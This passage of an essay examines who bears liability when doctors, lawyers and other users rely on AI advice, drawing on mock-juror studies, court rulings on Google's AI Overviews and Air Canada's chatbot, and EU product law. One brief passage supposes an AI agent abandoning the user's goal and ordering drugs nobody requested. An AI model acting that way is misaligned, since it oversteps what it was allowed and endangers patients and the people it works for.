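| **Model recommends half the dose (non-standard)** | She gives non-standard care, with the model's support | She gives standard care, against the model's advice |

If courts look only at custom, the model's advice does not affect the doctor's liability. She is protected if she gives the full dose, but risks liability if she halves it and the patient has a stroke. She therefore has a reason to use the model only to confirm what she would have done anyway. Yet a model that is right more often than she is may help patients most when it departs from standard care, for example because it has detected an unusually high risk of bleeding.

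### What mock jurors decide

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice claims, so researchers have tested how ordinary people judge these combinations. Kevin Tobia and colleagues published an early experiment in 2021, before doctors could use today's generative models. Ross reports in *Liability for following AI treatment recommendations not so clear-cut* that 2,000 US adults each read about one of the four combinations. The doctor's decision harmed the patient in every version, and participants judged how liable the doctor was.

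Participants considered the doctor less liable if she gave standard care, and also if she followed the AI's advice. Both factors favoured a doctor who accepted advice to give standard care, but only the first favoured a doctor who rejected non-standard advice and gave standard care. A court that looked only at custom would treat the two doctors alike. Tobia and colleagues concluded that potential jurors are more favourable to AI than legal scholars had feared.

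Every doctor in that experiment had consulted an AI system, so it cannot show whether people reward a doctor for following the advice or punish her for rejecting it. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) included a group without AI. *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence* (Xi and Shroff, 2025) describes their study, in which 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. They then answered one question, whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table gives the share who said no.

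| What participants read about the AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 63.5% |
| The AI also found nothing | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| The AI also found nothing, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

Xi and Shroff's summary gives the first two brain-bleed figures in one order but then implies the reverse. The table uses the implied order. The difference between the two figures was not significant.

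In these results, agreeing with the AI did not clearly protect the radiologist from blame, but people were more likely to blame her if she disagreed with it when it was right. This suggests that the effect of AI advice in the earlier experiment may have arisen mostly because people punished doctors who rejected it.

Information about error rates helped the radiologist. A fifth group read that the AI had found the abnormality but that half of its positive findings are false alarms, and this also made people less likely to side with the patient. It is not obvious that it should, because a flagged scan would still have a 50% chance of showing a bleed, which is an excellent reason to look again. Participants may have taken the figure to mean that the AI was no better than a coin toss.

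In March 2026, some of the same researchers published a study in *Nature Health* about when a radiologist sees the AI's result. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. In one version, she read the scan once, after the AI flagged it. In the other, she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Nearly 75% said she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice.

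The radiologist was equally wrong in both versions, so participants were responding to how she reached her conclusion. Their reaction seems reasonable, since a doctor who forms her own view first has two chances to notice the bleed. But a second look takes time, and a hospital could make it a formality that impresses jurors without helping patients.

Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that the threat of liability discourages radiologists from disagreeing with AI, because a plaintiff will use the disagreement against them if they are wrong. This then leads to unnecessary scans and anxiety for patients. In the dose example, the pressure to agree would usually push the doctor towards the right answer, but not for patients with mechanical heart valves.

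### What the experiments leave out

Mock jurors answer a question after reading a short description. They do not hear experts on both sides, receive instructions from a judge or argue with one another as real jurors do, and any of these could change the result. The participants in the two radiology experiments also judged only breach. A real jury that found the radiologist careless would still have to decide whether an earlier diagnosis would have saved the patient.

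All the cases in these experiments also ended badly. People who know that a patient suffered brain damage may find it obvious that the radiologist should have looked harder, and no group judged the same decision without knowing the outcome. None of the three experiments involved a fluent written argument from a generative model. The results are most useful for predicting which facts a lawyer will stress at trial and how much an insurer might pay to settle.

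Decided cases would be better evidence, but there are hardly any. In October 2025, the malpractice insurer's executive told Medical Economics that AI had not been central to the claim in any documented American medical malpractice case. By then, courts had identified many lawyers who had relied on cases invented by AI.

Doctors probably aren't more careful than lawyers, but their errors are much harder to discover. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* had a strong reason to look up every case, and they reported the missing ones within two weeks. A doctor has no such opponent when she changes a dose. A patient who has a stroke may never learn that a model recommended the change, let alone that the recommendation was wrong. Most malpractice claims also settle in private, and the rest can take years.

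Doctors seem to expect the blame. Medical Economics describes focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that they remained responsible when they used AI. They did not yet consider AI part of the standard of care, though many thought it would become so.

### When older law excuses reliance

Because courts have decided so few medical cases, older rules about relying on other people's advice offer some guidance. One of the most generous is Delaware's rule for company directors, who don't have to repeat an expert's work. Directors who rely in good faith on an expert's report are fully protected if they reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence and if the company chose the expert with reasonable care.

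Lawyers and doctors who rely on AI still have to use what they already know. In a 2011 Australian case, directors of the property group Centro had approved accounts that listed about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management had prepared the accounts and outside auditors had reviewed them. The court still held that the directors had breached their duties, because they knew about the debts and would have noticed the mistake if they had read the accounts carefully. A doctor would be in a similar position if she knew her patient had had a clot last spring but signed an order based on a summary that said he had never had one.

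American tax law makes a distinction that fits AI advice even better. In *United States v. Boyle* (1985), the executor of an estate relied on his lawyer to file the tax return, and the lawyer filed it three months late. The Supreme Court upheld the penalty because anyone can find out a deadline and meet it. But it said that a taxpayer may reasonably rely on a lawyer or accountant about whether he owes tax at all, because most taxpayers could not recognise an error in that kind of advice, and requiring a second opinion would defeat the purpose of asking an expert.

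Later decisions set conditions for this excuse. In *Neonatology Associates* (2000), the US Tax Court required that the adviser be a competent professional, the taxpayer give him the necessary and accurate information, and the taxpayer actually rely on his judgement in good faith.

Taxpayers usually cannot avoid a penalty by blaming their software. The Tax Court rejected that defense in *Bunney* (2000) because tax software is only as good as the information people enter into it. It made an exception in *Olsen* (2011) for a man who made a single mistake entering figures from an unfamiliar form and had otherwise tried carefully to get his return right.

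### Which adviser an AI model resembles

Judges and bar associations have mostly compared AI to a trainee. The comparison works for legal citations because the lawyer knows how to check them and has the sources to do it. A senior doctor checks a student's work because she is more likely than the student to be right, but she is not more likely to be right than the dosing model, so the comparison doesn't work there.

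The comparison with tax software is also only partly right. If the doctor enters the wrong weight and the model calculates the wrong dose, the mistake is hers. But ordinary tax software applies fixed rules, while the model balances the risk of bleeding against the risk of clotting in a way she can't inspect. The dose may therefore be wrong even if she entered everything correctly.

The model's role is most like that of an expert adviser. It could meet versions of the conditions in *Neonatology Associates* if the hospital had tested it on similar patients and the doctor had given it complete and accurate information. But the law excuses people who rely on an expert partly because the expert can lose a licence and be made to pay for bad advice. If relying on the model excused the doctor in the same way, the patient might have nobody to sue, unless the hospital or the developer were liable for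 the model's advice. Under the Delaware rule, the expert must also be a person, so a director could not simply name a chatbot as her expert.

The distinction in *Boyle* is useful because it depends more on the task than on the adviser. A lawyer can check for herself whether a case exists, just as a taxpayer can check a filing deadline, so she has no excuse for leaving it to ChatGPT. Deciding whether to halve a dose that no guideline covers is more like deciding whether a tax is due. A court would expect a doctor to notice more than a taxpayer would, because she is not a layperson. But directors also make decisions on other people's behalf, and the law still lets them rely on experts.

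A fair rule could combine these conditions. If the model's advice was wrong, the doctor would have a defence provided that the hospital had chosen and tested the model with care, the patient was of a kind it had been tested on, the doctor had given it correct information, and nothing she knew or could quickly look up counted against its advice. No court has yet adopted such a rule for AI advice, and until one does, a doctor can't be sure that taking care will protect her.

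## Responsibility of developers, employers and platforms

Even a doctor who took every reasonable precaution is the easiest person to blame for a patient's stroke, because her name is on the order. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this general pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to a failure takes the blame for a system she barely controlled. This protects the system's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

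### When checking creates a moral crumple zone

Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, and nothing there showed that a worker had left other valves closed two days earlier. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident and had kept the reactor running.

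Someone can be at fault and still take blame that belongs to others. Elish doesn't deny that the operators made a serious mistake, but she objects that a story about it leaves out the people who decided what the operators could see. She also mentions the self-driving Uber car that killed a woman crossing an Arizona road with her bicycle in 2018. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that the driver's phone had distracted her, but they also criticised the company's safety culture.

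Making the user the validator puts her in a moral crumple zone when she lacks the time or information to check the advice, someone else could more easily have prevented the error, and no one else's part is investigated. The lawyer in *Mata* was not in one, since he could have looked up the cases in minutes. Susan would be in one if her employer blamed her for a bias visible only across 100 vacancies. The doctor would be in one if an inquiry blamed her for a weakness in the model that only the developer knew about, but not if the dosing guide would have exposed the error.

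### What terms of service require of the user

Contracts often specify who must check an AI tool's output. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026), a preprint published in August and revised in September, compares the documentation for four AI coding agents with 18 policy documents from seven companies. One of the companies is GitHub, which hosts programmers' code and has an agent that can write code and propose changes to it.

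GitHub's terms make individual users responsible for reviewing, testing and validating any output before they use it. Farrag and Saber searched three documents that apply to GitHub's volume-licence customers, which are businesses, and none contains this duty. Of the 21 expressions they looked for that might signal such a duty, nine appear in the individual terms and none in the business terms for generative AI. Those business terms instead make the customer solely responsible for any application or agent it creates.

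The evidence is too thin to conclude that GitHub puts the burden of checking on the customers with the least bargaining power. Farrag and Saber point out that the law may impose a duty even if a contract doesn't mention it, and they did not retrieve every document that GitHub's agreement refers to. Businesses may also need fewer explicit instructions than consumers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic states a duty to check in both its consumer and its commercial terms. The coding company Sourcegraph tells business customers that they are "solely responsible for reviewing and validating any Outputs before use".

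Farrag and Saber found no record that would show whether a user had done what the terms require. GitHub's audit log records that someone submitted a review, but not whether they approved the change or what they examined. By default, a person must click a button to allow automated tests to run on the agent's code, but they can do this without reading any of it.

The terms of another company, Cursor, make users responsible for evaluating its suggestions. But Cursor also sells a product that evaluates proposed changes and approves those below a risk level the user chooses. A user who turns it on is still responsible for judgements she did not make. She bears some blame because she chose to delegate them, but Cursor designed the product and knows far more than she does about how well it judges risk.

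These contracts bind only the company and its customer. The stroke patient never agreed to the dosing model's terms, so a clause requiring the doctor or hospital to check every answer cannot by itself take away his claim against the developer. The clause also does not make the answers any easier to check.

### The Munich ruling on Google's AI Overviews

In a case about AI Overviews, the summaries Google writes above its search links, a German court considered the argument that users should check the output themselves. In January 2026, someone searched for the name of a Munich publisher together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and stated that the publisher was known for dubious business practices. It linked the publisher and its subsidiary to other companies associated with subscription traps. According to PPC Land (2026),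 a marketing news site, the first source cited was a law firm's article that mentioned neither the publisher nor its subsidiary.

The publishers' lawyer emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the publishers complained again through its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information.

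On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) granted most of the preliminary injunction that the publishers requested. Google may not repeat the claims that the publishers trap customers in subscriptions, change names to avoid identification or demand payment from people who have already paid. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000. The court rejected two of the publishers' requests, one of which concerned a sentence that neither overview contained. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs.

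German courts have long held that a search engine must act only after someone reports an obvious violation, because it merely helps people find what others have written. In its written judgment, LG München I (2026) declined to extend this protection to AI Overviews, because they presented the results in their own words and under their own headings, and made claims that none of the linked pages contained. The court treated the statements as Google's own because Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms. It added that people do not need AI Overviews to use the internet, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources.

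The court also reasoned that if Google had to remove only obvious falsehoods, people harmed by less obvious ones might have nobody to sue. The publishers could not sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the false claims.

Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to blindly trust information from AI. The court replied that a speaker remains liable for a false statement even if further research would refute it. It compared an overview to a newspaper's front page, where the publisher is liable for a headline that makes sense by itself even if the article inside corrects it. The overview gave readers no hint that it might be unreliable, so they had no particular reason to check. The court also observed that the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it if everyone had to open every link.

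That last point applies to many AI products. It is inconsistent for a developer to advertise the time its tool saves and then defend itself by saying that users should have repeated the work. Checking the linked sources may not help users much either. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) describes an analysis in which the overviews were right 91% of the time, but the linked sources did not support 56% of the correct answers.

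### What the ruling leaves open

The ruling is of limited help to users, because the publishers had not relied on the overviews. The overviews had defamed them, and they could not have protected themselves by checking anything. The court therefore did not decide whether Google would owe money to a reader who believed a false overview and lost a contract. It also did not need to find Google at fault, because German law allows an injunction against whoever causes this kind of harm. Because the publishers had complained, the court left open whether Google's duty to examine an overview begins only when someone complains.

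Like the publishers, the stroke patient did not consult the model and had no chance to check its answer. But in his case the user was a doctor who owed him care. The ruling suggests that a developer isn't freed from responsibility merely because a user might have caught the error, but it doesn't follow that the user is freed from hers.

The Munich ruling may also be overturned on appeal. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal. *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (The Decoder, 2026) quotes the company's view that the case concerns "specific and narrow errors" and not how AI Overviews work in general.

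Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court refused an injunction in a case about AI-generated content on imitation perfumes (LG Berlin II, 2026). The perfume company's claims concerned trade marks and unfair competition, so the two cases differ, but according to The Decoder the Berlin court treated AI Overviews as another form of search result. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) lists three other German decisions that are in line with the Munich judgment. Germany's Federal Court of Justice can consider the question in an appeal against one of them, which was issued by a court in Hamm.

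### The passenger who believed a chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is closer to the problem of reliance. After a death in his family, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. The chatbot's answer was that he could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, but it linked to a page on the airline's website with the opposite policy. When Air Canada refused to pay, Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

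The airline argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", as Schneier (2026) recounts in *AI and Liability*. The tribunal rejected this. It also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, because he had no reason to think one part of the website was more accurate than another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages.

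So a company can be liable to someone who relied on its AI without checking, even when the correct information was one click away. But Moffatt was a customer asking the airline about its own rules, and the airline knew the right answer. A doctor has professional training and a duty to the patient, and it may be that nobody knows the right dose. The ruling also concerned the company that deployed the chatbot, which in the dose example would be the hospital.

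Schneier argues more generally that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. If a company would be liable for a false summary by a human writer, it should be liable for the same summary by a model. Otherwise, companies could avoid liability by replacing people with software. California has already barred a version of Air Canada's argument. Under a 2025 law, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself merely by saying the system acted autonomously.

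### Liability for defective products

The patient could also claim compensation under the EU's 2024 directive on defective products, which requires no proof of fault. He would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect harmed him. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given how the developer presents it and how people will foreseeably use it. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law.

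The directive makes some of this easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if one is likely and the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. The patient can also claim the full amount from the developer even if someone else failed to act, such as a doctor who skipped a check. The developer may then be able to recover part of the money from the doctor or the hospital.

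The main difficulty is still the definition of a defect. Wei, Verona and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability matters*, argue that it doesn't cover software that performs badly without being unsafe. They think it is debatable whether a diagnostic program that misses a tumour is defective. Their argument is less persuasive for a dosing model, since a wrong dose is plainly dangerous. Even so, one wrong answer is weak evidence of a defect if the developer disclosed how often the model would be wrong. The patient would have a stronger case if he had a mechanical heart valve and the developer had sold the model for all adults without disclosing that it is wrong for 40% of patients like him.

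Cost may also deter patients from suing the developer. Wei and colleagues cite a study that found only 547 product liability cases in 25 EU countries between 2000 and 2016, under the previous directive. They attribute this partly to the cost of litigation, which rises with the complexity of the technology. A patient who cannot afford experts on neural networks may sue the doctor or the hospital even if the developer was mainly at fault, and the doctor could again become the crumple zone that absorbs the blame.

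Stricter liability could also discourage good products. Suppose 1,000 patients need a decision about their dose. The doctor alone gets 150 wrong, but most of these errors do not involve negligence, so nobody pays for them. With the model, there are 50 errors, but the developer might have to pay for all of them. If that made the model so expensive that the hospital stopped using it, patients would suffer three times as many errors. A hospital that values avoiding those 100 errors should be willing to pay more for the model, but hospital budgets do not always account for that benefit.

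The directive provides for compensation for injury, property damage and loss of data, but not for discrimination. A woman whom Susan's ranking tool unfairly marked down would have to rely on other laws.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people bring fault-based claims. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a company's fault caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. The withdrawal made little difference to advisory tools. According to the proposal's preamble, the new rules did not need to cover cases in which a system only gave advice and a human then decided what to do, because tracing such harm to a human act is no harder than usual. That may be true of causation, but it is much harder to establish whether the human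 could have recognised the error.

### A duty to give users something to check

*Acting with AI* (Yao, June 2026) proposes that when people are likely to rely on a system's recommendation for an important decision, its developer should have to help them check it by providing sources, confidence estimates and warnings about questions on which the system had little training data.

Yao compares the system to a consultant. A professional who follows a consultant's advice should question it and reject obvious mistakes, but she can do so only if the consultant is honest about how certain he is. If he presents a guess as an established fact, American law may hold him liable for negligent misrepresentation. Liability requires that, in the course of business, he carelessly gave someone false information for guidance, and that the person justifiably relied on it and suffered a loss.

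Yao applies this to *Mata* by imagining two interfaces. If the interface had presented the invented cases as if retrieved from a database, the developer might share liability. If it had labelled them as unverified text and displayed an instruction to look them up, the lawyers would be mainly responsible.

The proposal would help the doctor if she could use the information to identify which answers to doubt, and she would have less of an excuse if she ignored a warning about a particular answer. A notice that AI can make mistakes, shown under every answer, would not help her decide which ones to check.

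Developers may prefer to give a warning because it can protect them from liability. In American cases about prescription drugs, a manufacturer that adequately warns the doctor may have no further duty to warn the patient. Yao would apply similar reasoning to AI tools for professionals. Courts would then have to require warnings specific enough to act on. Otherwise, a developer could shift responsibility to the doctor with a warning too vague to be useful.

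Yao acknowledges that the proposal is untested and that displays of uncertainty may overload users. People may also get used to confirmation requests and click through them. The evidence is mixed. Coloured warnings improved physicians' diagnoses in one trial, but sources that seemed to support a wrong answer misled dermatologists in another study.

Yao would also require developers or deployers to keep secure logs of what the user asked and what the system did. If the logs were missing or incomplete, a court could hold this against whoever controlled them. Such logs would partly fill the gap in GitHub's records. But a record of what appeared on the doctor's screen and what she clicked doesn't prove that she thought about it.

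### Employer liability

Employers generally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work. If the hospital employs the doctor and she carelessly ignored the dosing guide, the patient can usually recover damages from the hospital, even if the doctor cannot afford to pay. This rule does not help the patient if the doctor was careful, because it makes the hospital liable only for an employee's negligence.

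One way to extend the rule, in the spirit of Schneier's argument, is to treat a model's advice like advice from a member of staff. If a hospital pharmacist carelessly recommended half the dose, the hospital would have to pay even if the doctor had reasonably trusted the pharmacist. The hospital could also have to pay when the recommendation comes from a model. A court would ask whether a competent pharmacist with the same information could reasonably have given that answer, so it would not need to decide whether software can be careless.

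It makes sense to place this liability on the hospital, which chose the model, can test it on its own patients and can stop using it. Comparing the model with a person would set a demanding standard, though, because models make some mistakes that people rarely make. A hospital might have to pay damages for an absurd error by a model that is safer overall than any pharmacist. That seems acceptable if the patient could have recovered damages for the same error by a person. But a small clinic cannot test a model as a large hospital can, so it would need insurance or a right to recover the money from the developer.

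The comparison is harder to apply when a system acts without approval. Employers are usually not liable when an employee abandons work for personal purposes, which lawyers call a frolic. Yao suggests that when an AI agent similarly abandons the user's goal, liability should pass to the developer. If a hospital's agent began ordering drugs nobody had asked for, this would protect a doctor who had only asked it to summarise a record. It would not protect the doctor who uses the dosing model, because the model answers the question she asked.

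### How liability rules change what doctors do

Liability rules also affect how people use a tool. Wei and colleagues built a simple mathematical model of this effect with two extreme kinds of AI system. An "Oracle" gives a diagnosis without explanation, while an "AI Colleague" explains its conclusion as well as a human doctor would.

In the model, the Oracle is right with probability *p*, and a doctor who is fully liable for a mistake loses an amount *L*. If she rejects correct advice, she bears all of the liability. If she follows wrong advice, she bears only a share *s*, because she can argue that a reasonable doctor would have agreed with the system or that the developer is to blame. Her expected loss is therefore *s*(1 − *p*)*L* from following the advice and *pL* from rejecting it, so following is safer for her whenever *p* is greater than *s*/(1 + *s*).

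| Her share of the liability for following wrong advice | Following is safer for her when the advice is more likely to be right than |
|---|---|
| 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 9% |

A doctor who bears half the liability would therefore be better off following a system that is right only 40% of the time. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine, meaning treatment that protects the doctor from lawsuits instead of helping the patient.

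The model makes the danger look greater than it is because it omits the doctor's own knowledge. If she answers about 85% of yes-or-no questions correctly, the Oracle answers about 40% correctly, and their errors are independent, the Oracle is right in only 11% of their disagreements (0.06 / 0.57). She would then be safer rejecting its advice unless her share of the liability was below about 12%.

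In some cases, however, reduced liability can make it slightly safer for a doctor to follow advice that is probably wrong. When the dosing model and the doctor disagree about a patient with a mechanical heart valve, the model is right only 21% of the time. If the doctor would bear a quarter of the liability for following wrong advice, her expected loss is about 0.20*L* (0.25 × 0.79) if she follows the model's advice and 0.21*L* if she rejects it.

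With the AI Colleague, Wei and colleagues assume that she is fully liable for following wrong advice as well as for rejecting correct advice, because the explanation lets her tell the difference. She can follow every answer, with an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, or assess each one. Two further numbers between 0 and 1 describe her diligence, *k*, and how well the system explains itself, *E*. The model sets her chance of catching an error at *kpE* and her chance of wrongly rejecting a correct answer at (1 − *k*)(1 − *pE*). Assessing each answer is then safer for her if

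*k* > (1 − *pE*) / ((1 − *p*)*E* + 1 − *pE*).

With a perfect explanation, the diligence threshold is 0.5, so even a moderately diligent doctor is better off thinking for herself. With an explanation half as good and a system that is right 95% of the time, she would need a diligence of about 0.95. Wei and colleagues conclude that regulators should consider explainability as well as accuracy when they certify diagnostic systems.

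This result depends heavily on formulas that were chosen for convenience and not tested on doctors. In the formulas, errors are easier to catch when a system is more accurate, whereas research on vigilance suggests that people get worse at noticing errors as they become rarer. For example, a doctor might catch 60% of the dosing model's errors. Under the formulas, a doctor given a perfect explanation wrongly rejects only 1.8% of the model's correct answers, so assessing each answer reduces her errors from 5 to 3.75 in 100. If she actually rejected 5% of them, as in the earlier example, her errors would rise to 6.75 in 100, and she would be safer following every answer, even with a perfect explanation.

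The AI Colleague also gives developers a reason to add explanations whether or not they help. Wei and colleagues note that explainability transfers responsibility to the doctor. They would hold the developer liable if an explanation misrepresented how the system reached its conclusion, but this would be difficult to prove. In the experiment on threatened animals, people accepted most of the wrong answers that came with an AI explanation. A court that assumed an explanation had enabled the doctor to spot the error could therefore create a moral crumple zone.

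### Compensation and taking responsibility in advance

A legislature could avoid most of these disputes by paying injured patients from a fund, regardless of who was at fault. New Zealand pays for many treatment injuries this way. The stroke patient would probably get money sooner than through a lawsuit, and a doctor who did not fear being sued might be more willing to tell him what had happened.

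Yao objects that insurance settles who pays but not who is responsible, and that it can make developers less careful. A fund could address the second problem by charging more to developers whose models cause more harm. The first is harder to fix with money, because a payment would not make a careless doctor any less to blame. Even if everyone had been careful and the patient had been paid, the patient could still reasonably ask why the hospital used the model, whether it knew about such errors and what it would now change.

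Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that, before an autonomous weapon is deployed, a person of high standing could accept responsibility for whatever it does. She would face the consequences, including punishment, even if she had done nothing else to cause the harm.

People can agree to take on some kinds of responsibility, but not guilt. A man who volunteers to go to prison for his brother's theft does not become a thief, and punishing him would be unjust even though he consented. But someone who guarantees a friend's loan owes the money if the friend cannot pay, despite having done nothing wrong. Similarly, a hospital's medical director could promise to explain the model's errors to patients, apologise on the hospital's behalf and make sure they receive compensation.

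The promise would have to come with authority over the model. Before the ward used the model, the director would sign a statement of how the hospital had tested it, how often it was wrong, which patients it should not be used for and why the remaining risk was worth taking. She would see reports of errors and could withdraw the model. If she ignored a series of bad answers about patients with kidney disease, she would be to blame in the ordinary way for ignoring them. If the hospital gave her the title without the reports or the authority, it would only have shifted the blame from staff on the ward to another person with little control over the model.

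Signing such a statement also gives the director a reason to ask hard questions while there is still time to act on the answers. The doctor who later signs the order for one patient should be responsible for what she knew and could check, but she should not have to vouch for the whole model, because she did not choose it and cannot remove it from the ward.
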